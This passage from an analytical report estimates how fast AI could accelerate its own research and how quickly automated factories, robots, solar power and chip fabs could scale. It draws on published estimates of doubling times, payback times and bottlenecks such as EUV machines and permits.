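Under the last estimate, AI research would already be above the threshold. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort also grew tenfold a year, the threshold would return to 15%.

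The 9% is just as uncertain. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of about 4 times. These are self-reported estimates of AI's total benefit, but the calculation depends on the added benefit of one more point on the index. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

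### Experiments that could settle the question

The most direct test would be for a developer to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the number of AI systems doing research instead of the number of people. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

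Doubling one input may be too small a change for estimating the elasticity of substitution between inputs. With twice the labor, research output rises 1.3-fold if the elasticity is 0.5 and 1.5-fold if it is 2.58, and managers could hardly tell those results apart. With ten times the labor, output rises 1.8-fold and 4.6-fold, respectively. Using AI researchers would make a tenfold increase much easier to test.

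Developers would also need to repeat the test with models of different sizes. If teams working on larger models need more compute to make the same progress, the near-frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate is more accurate. If small experiments remain just as informative, the version based on raw compute is more accurate.

Davidson proposes measuring scale-dependent progress by having a developer train a model with its newest algorithms but only last year's amount of compute. A developer could also give some of its researchers a stronger AI than the rest use, and compare what the two groups achieve. This second test would directly measure the productivity gain per index point, which Cunningham and colleagues could compare with their 15% threshold.

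OpenAI could help without new experiments by publishing the training compute of the 13 models in its loss record. If compute jumped after February 2026, the faster progress would be weak evidence that AI can advance without more chips. If compute stayed on its old trend, then OpenAI's algorithms and data have started to improve much faster, and a chip shortage would slow AI progress less than the proportional model predicts.

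## How fast AI and robots could build fabs and power plants

AI already helps engineers design chips and write the software that runs on them, but people still do nearly all the physical work of building fabs, data centers and power plants. If AI could direct that work, or do it with robots, the supply of compute could grow as fast as factories and robots could build more factories and robots. By the main estimates, a fully automated economy could double in size about once a year.

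### AI in chip design and construction today

Chip designers usually describe a circuit in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies what the circuit does at each tick of its clock. They then turn the code into a layout, the pattern that a fab prints. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that an AI agent from their startup, Verkor, did both steps in 12 hours, turning a 219-word description into the layout of a complete processor about as fast as a low-end Intel chip from 2011. The layout is only 70 micrometers on each side. An H100's processor die has more than 160,000 times the area, though much of the die repeats the same circuits.

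*Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using agents on 11 design tasks. In the best one, the agent first described the circuit in a more abstract language and then refined the resulting RTL code. These circuits ran on average 2.6 times as fast as circuits an agent wrote directly in RTL. The study compared agents only with each other, so human engineers might still do better.

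Claims about commercial AI chips are harder to check. In June, OpenAI (2026) said it had taken its first chip, Jalapeño, from design to production in nine months with help from its own models. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the start of design work to mid-2024, two years before the announcement, so the nine months probably leave out part of the project. It also benchmarks the chip and rates it better than Nvidia's Blackwell, which is good evidence of the chip's quality but doesn't show how much AI contributed to it.

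In August, OpenAI said its latest models were speeding up work to optimize and program the Jalapeño chip. In November, it added that its models had improved some of the chip's circuits and that it was using the same approach on AMD's hardware. OpenAI sells these models, so it has reason to stress their contribution. A fair test would give the same task to a team without the models.

Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, its system that writes and tests programs, made one of the main calculations in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster. This shortened training by only 1%, because training also involves other work. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which freed 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. A stock of compute that grows 2.5-fold a year grows by 0.7% in about three days.

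AI has less to add in running fabs, because they are already highly automated. Overhead carriers move wafers between machines, and software schedules the work and looks for defects. AI could still increase the share of chips that work, but it can't add many hours to a production line that runs day and night. Data centers depend more on construction crews and electricians, who are in short supply at some sites.

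### AI directing human workers

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could take over physical production in three stages. At first, people would do the manual work while AI told them how. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them and give advice, and AI would coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

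| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2-fold | A firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run companies | 3-fold | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2-fold | People who lose office jobs to AI take up physical work |

The estimate for better-run companies is probably too high. Using similar data, Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving finds in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* that plants near the top of their industry produce about 50% more than the average from the same inputs. Only about a third of the spread between plants comes from things AI could improve, such as management. The rest comes from prices, location and measurement error. On these figures, better management would raise output by about 15% instead of threefold, and the total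 gain would be less than fivefold.

The gain would be even smaller for chip production, because new workers can't process more wafers on machines that are already busy. Having AI direct workers would help more with building fabs, data centers and power lines, where skilled labor is often scarce.

### The first doubling of robots

In the second stage, robots would replace the human workers. A group of factories would make parts for machines, which would make more machines, including robots, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long such a system would take to double, assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control it.

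In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, they would need about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth, which is one estimate of how long it would take to double that capital. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could make the process two to four times as fast, reducing the doubling time to a year or less.

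The other estimate asks how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and is twice as productive per hour, would do six times as much:

$100,000 per robot ÷ (6 × $40,000 a year) ≈ 5 months

But the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of its factory, because companies spread that cost over many years. If they normally spread it over ten years but the number of robots has to double in one, that part of the price becomes ten times as large. Building factories quickly also costs more. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the doubling time to one or two years, then cut it to about a year because AI would replace expensive human engineers and managers.

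The paper's final estimate is about a year, but an appendix suggests "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. The manufacturing estimate also counts all value equally, even though a food factory can't make robots.

### How learning shortens later doublings

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. If robots become half as expensive to build, the same factories can build twice as many, and the number of robots grows twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar expect that the number of robots will have to double one to five times before the cost halves. For the economy as a whole, it takes about three doublings.

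If the first doubling takes a year and the cost halves after every k doublings, then:

length of doubling number n = 2^(−(n−1)/k) years

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for ten doublings (1,000-fold growth) | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 10 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 15 weeks |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 7 weeks |
| 1 | 2 years | 17 hours |

The last row is almost certainly impossible. Davidson and Hadshar use animals as a rough limit on how fast complex machines could reproduce. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. The economy would probably need the third stage, nanotechnology, to approach such speeds. In that stage, very small machines build larger objects. Small machines can copy themselves faster because they have less material to assemble.

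Learning has little effect at first. Even if the cost halves after every three doublings, the first two doublings take 1.8 years instead of two. Chip and power supply over the next few years therefore depends most on how long the first doubling takes.

### Payback times

Binder uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the approach in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to forecast America's 1950 steel needs to within a few percent. Binder replaces the workers in the tables with robots and computers and calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

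A sector's payback time is how long new capacity takes to produce as much of the sector's product as was used to build it, including what suppliers used. For a power plant, this is the time it takes to generate the electricity used in building it, including the electricity used to make its steel and machinery. A sector can't double in less than about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) times its payback time. The factor is less than one because new capacity helps to build more capacity as soon as it is finished.

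An invented economy with only power plants and machine factories shows how the method works:

- Building a 1 GW power plant takes 1,000 machines. Making those machines uses as much electricity as the plant generates in six months, so the payback time for power is six months.
- A factory that makes 1,000 machines a year is itself built from 250 machines, which it can make in three months. The payback time for machines is three months.

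If each sector could grow independently, these figures would allow power to double every 4.2 months and machines every 2.1 months. But each sector depends on the other. To make another 1,000 machines a year, the economy needs a new factory (250 machines) and half a gigawatt of new power (500 machines). A factory of that size takes nine months to make those 750 machines so, with compounding, the whole economy doubles every 6.2 months.

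Improving the sector with the longest payback time would speed up growth the most. If power plants needed half as many machines, the economy would double every 4.2 months. Halving the number of machines in each factory would only reduce the doubling time to 5.2 months.

Binder does this calculation with about 400 industries in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*. He assumes robots cost $30,000 each, mining becomes twice as expensive, and new buildings tie up resources for an average of six months before they produce anything. The economy then doubles every 14 months if plants run as hard as they could in a national emergency, or every nine months if they never stop. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), the doubling time is 20 months if people consume half of the output.

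Energy is the tightest sector, according to Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, but how much this matters depends on where the energy comes from:

| | Today's energy sources | Electricity from solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| Payback time, oil and gas | 41 days | 4 days |
| Payback time, electric power | 30 days | 19 months |
| Payback time, machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Payback time, iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
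| Doubling time of the whole economy | 7 months | 17 months |

With fossil fuels, the doubling time is seven months, and no single sector comes close to setting that limit alone. If energy were free, the doubling time would fall only to about five and a half months. With solar panels, it is 17 months, mostly because the power sector alone needs at least 13 months to double. These doubling times leave out construction delays and the cost of deeper mines.

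### The economy's growth and compute's growth

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling every seven to nine months, faster than the economy doubles in Binder's main estimate. But part of that growth comes from better chips, so the electrical power AI needs is a better measure of the physical expansion. It doubles about every 14 months.

An economy that doubled every year could therefore keep up with AI. The table shows how fast compute would grow if AI's share of the economy stayed the same and chips kept improving by 40% a year.

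| Doubling time of the economy | Case in Binder's work | Growth of AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | No fossil fuels, at today's costs | 2.0-fold a year |
| 20 months | Half of output reinvested | 2.1-fold a year |
| 12 months | Main estimate, rounded | 2.8-fold a year |
| 8 months | Production methods suited to robots | 4.0-fold a year |
| 4 months | The same, with more optimistic assumptions | 11-fold a year |

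At a yearly doubling, compute would grow slightly faster than the current 2.5-fold trend, and AI would no longer need a rising share of electricity and spending. But growth would stay at that rate unless the economy also found better ways of making things, so self-sustaining acceleration depends on technology as well as robots.

The last two rows come from Part 3 of Binder's series, where he changes production methods but adds no new technology. A robot economy could do without offices and build cheap equipment that wears out sooner, since most of today's machines last much longer than a fast-growing economy needs. It could also return to older methods that used more workers and fewer machines, because robot workers would be cheap.

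None of these rates would apply immediately, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow that fast. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation became possible, and another two years to double again. Generation would grow about 19% a year during the first doubling, so AI would still have to take a rising share of the power. If AI could do all human work at the start of 2028, generation would first double around 2032.

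Binder's calculation also assumes full automation and doesn't estimate how likely that is. A commentator who reposted the interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible, but writes that his analyses "say very little about its likelihood".

### How many robots factories could make

Factories would need millions of capable robots before any of this could start. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated current production for Epoch AI in April:

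| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The trend for humanoids is a poor guide, because most buyers want them for research or publicity. Denain and Rivière therefore also looked at how fast factories had responded to sudden demand. During the Second World War, the annual growth of American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. The synthetic rubber industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with wartime funding.

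They then imagined that robots could do most manual work from the end of 2027 and that money was no obstacle. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though American car makers could convert a plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs about six of one type, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 robots. If demand is strong, manufacturers might increase reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

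Denain and Rivière conclude that factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would take unusual luck. If each robot worked around the clock at a person's pace, 10 million of them would do the work of about 40 million people, several times the number who work in American construction. But factories would reach these rates only at the end of the decade, so the robots would do most of their building after 2030.

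The estimate could be too low because it assumes that people manage the expansion and leaves out robots that help make more robots. It could also be too high, because it assumes that capable robots arrive within about a year. The starting rate of production matters too. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* calculates that if production doubled every year, it would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion. Converting car factories would skip many of the early doublings.

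### Solar panels that repay their energy faster

A solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy that went into making it, which seems to rule out a power system that doubles every few weeks. Binder replies that manufacturers build today's panels to last decades. In a fast-growing economy, a panel would only have to last long enough to help build several others.

He therefore designed a panel to last one year. It is a thin plastic film that robots roll out and staple to the ground, and it weighs about 100 grams per square meter. Making a square meter takes 4.08 million joules, and in a sunny place the film delivers an average of 40 watts:

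4.08 million joules ÷ 40 watts ≈ 28 hours

Cables, batteries and 1,000 kilometers of transmission lines raise the payback time to about ten days. Binder then adds the energy and time needed to build the factories, and estimates that this system could double in about 16 days at best.

The design shows that physics allows solar power to grow much faster, but it isn't ready to build. It relies on perovskite, a material that manufacturers don't yet use at scale in this kind of panel, and on a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. For the next few years, ordinary panels, which take a year to generate the energy used to make them, are a better guide to how fast solar can grow. Even that year is short compared with the five-year wait for a large gas turbine, so the time panels need to recover that energy doesn't limit power for AI today.

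### EUV machines

One reader of Part 1 objected that the supply of leading-edge chips would probably limit growth first. Binder answered that chip factories are a small part of the economy's capital and that the economy could make up for long delays by building more of them. But he hadn't examined the question in detail, and he accepted that his tables might hide the problem within a larger sector.

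EUV machines show how that could happen. The economy can't make leading-edge chips without them, but they cost only a small fraction as much as the data centers they supply, so they appear as a minor expense in a table that measures everything in dollars. Even if ASML's output grows 30% a year as planned, it will double only every 2.6 years.

How much this matters depends on how many chips AI workers need. Binder assumes that one server with eight H100s could replace about 130 workers. Replacing all of the roughly 160 million American workers would then take about 10 million H100s, half of what the world had bought by the end of 2025. But this figure relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power that spans four orders of magnitude. If AI workers needed 100 times as much compute, replacing all American workers would take a billion H100s, and chip production could easily hold back the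 rest of the economy.

Automation might also relieve the shortage. For example, AI that learned the skills of Zeiss's mirror makers could let the company expand faster. If some jobs couldn't be automated, people freed from other work could do them. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. Shifting workers works for jobs that people can learn quickly, but making mirrors for EUV machines probably isn't one of them.

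### Construction time and permits

A half-built factory uses steel and labor but produces nothing. Binder shows the effect with a simple equation:

g = r × e^(−g × wait)

Here g is the growth rate, r is the growth rate without delays, and the wait is the average time between making a piece of capital and using it. The table starts from an economy that would double in ten months without delays. The last column shows what happens if its factories become twice as productive.

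| Average wait | Doubling time | Doubling time with twice the productivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 15 months |
| 5 years | 34 months | 26 months |

The longer the wait, the less it helps to have better factories. The average wait is about half the construction time, because builders use some of the materials near the end. So a fab that takes three years to build has an average wait of about 18 months, three times what Binder assumes for buildings in his main estimate.

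Permits add to the delay in a different way, because builders can apply early and don't use up materials while they wait. But if construction doubles every year and permits take five years, builders have to apply today for 32 times as many sites as they are using now. Local governments that already struggle with data center applications would be unlikely to approve them all.

Forethought's introduction to an interview with Binder describes yearly doubling as possible even with "heavy regulation". In Part 3, however, Binder gets his faster rates partly by assuming that AI eliminates regulatory delays. He also argues that no country could hold back growth for long, because another would allow it and become far richer. That is a good argument against a permanent halt, but a fab in a permissive country would still need ASML's machines, which governments already restrict.

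### Raw materials and physical tests

Raw materials are a weaker objection. Mining makes up only about 1% of the economy's output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth by much. Copper is one of the harder cases, because miners have already used up most of the richest ore. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains 0.5% today. Binder estimates that mines for metals such as copper and nickel would need two to three times as much equipment per ton over the first several doublings of the economy. Aluminum is plentiful and could replace copper in most wiring.

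Oil would run short sooner. Building enough factories and equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. The economy would then have to either rely more on coal and gas, which would greatly damage the climate, or switch to solar and nuclear power and grow more slowly.

Physical tests are harder to speed up. A leading-edge wafer spends around three months in the fab, so engineers who change an early step may have to wait that long to see whether the finished chips work. AI can plan better tests and run many at once, but when each test depends on the result of the last, a fab can complete only about four a year. Concrete also takes time to harden, and reducing defects in a new fab takes time even when its design is copied from an existing one.

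Most of this testing is unnecessary in Binder's main estimate, which assumes that robots copy factories that already work. The faster rates in the learning table depend on finding better designs, so these delays are more likely to affect them. Solar panels and simple robots should improve fastest, because manufacturers can test a new version within days or weeks. Chip processes will probably improve more slowly, even with unlimited AI researchers.
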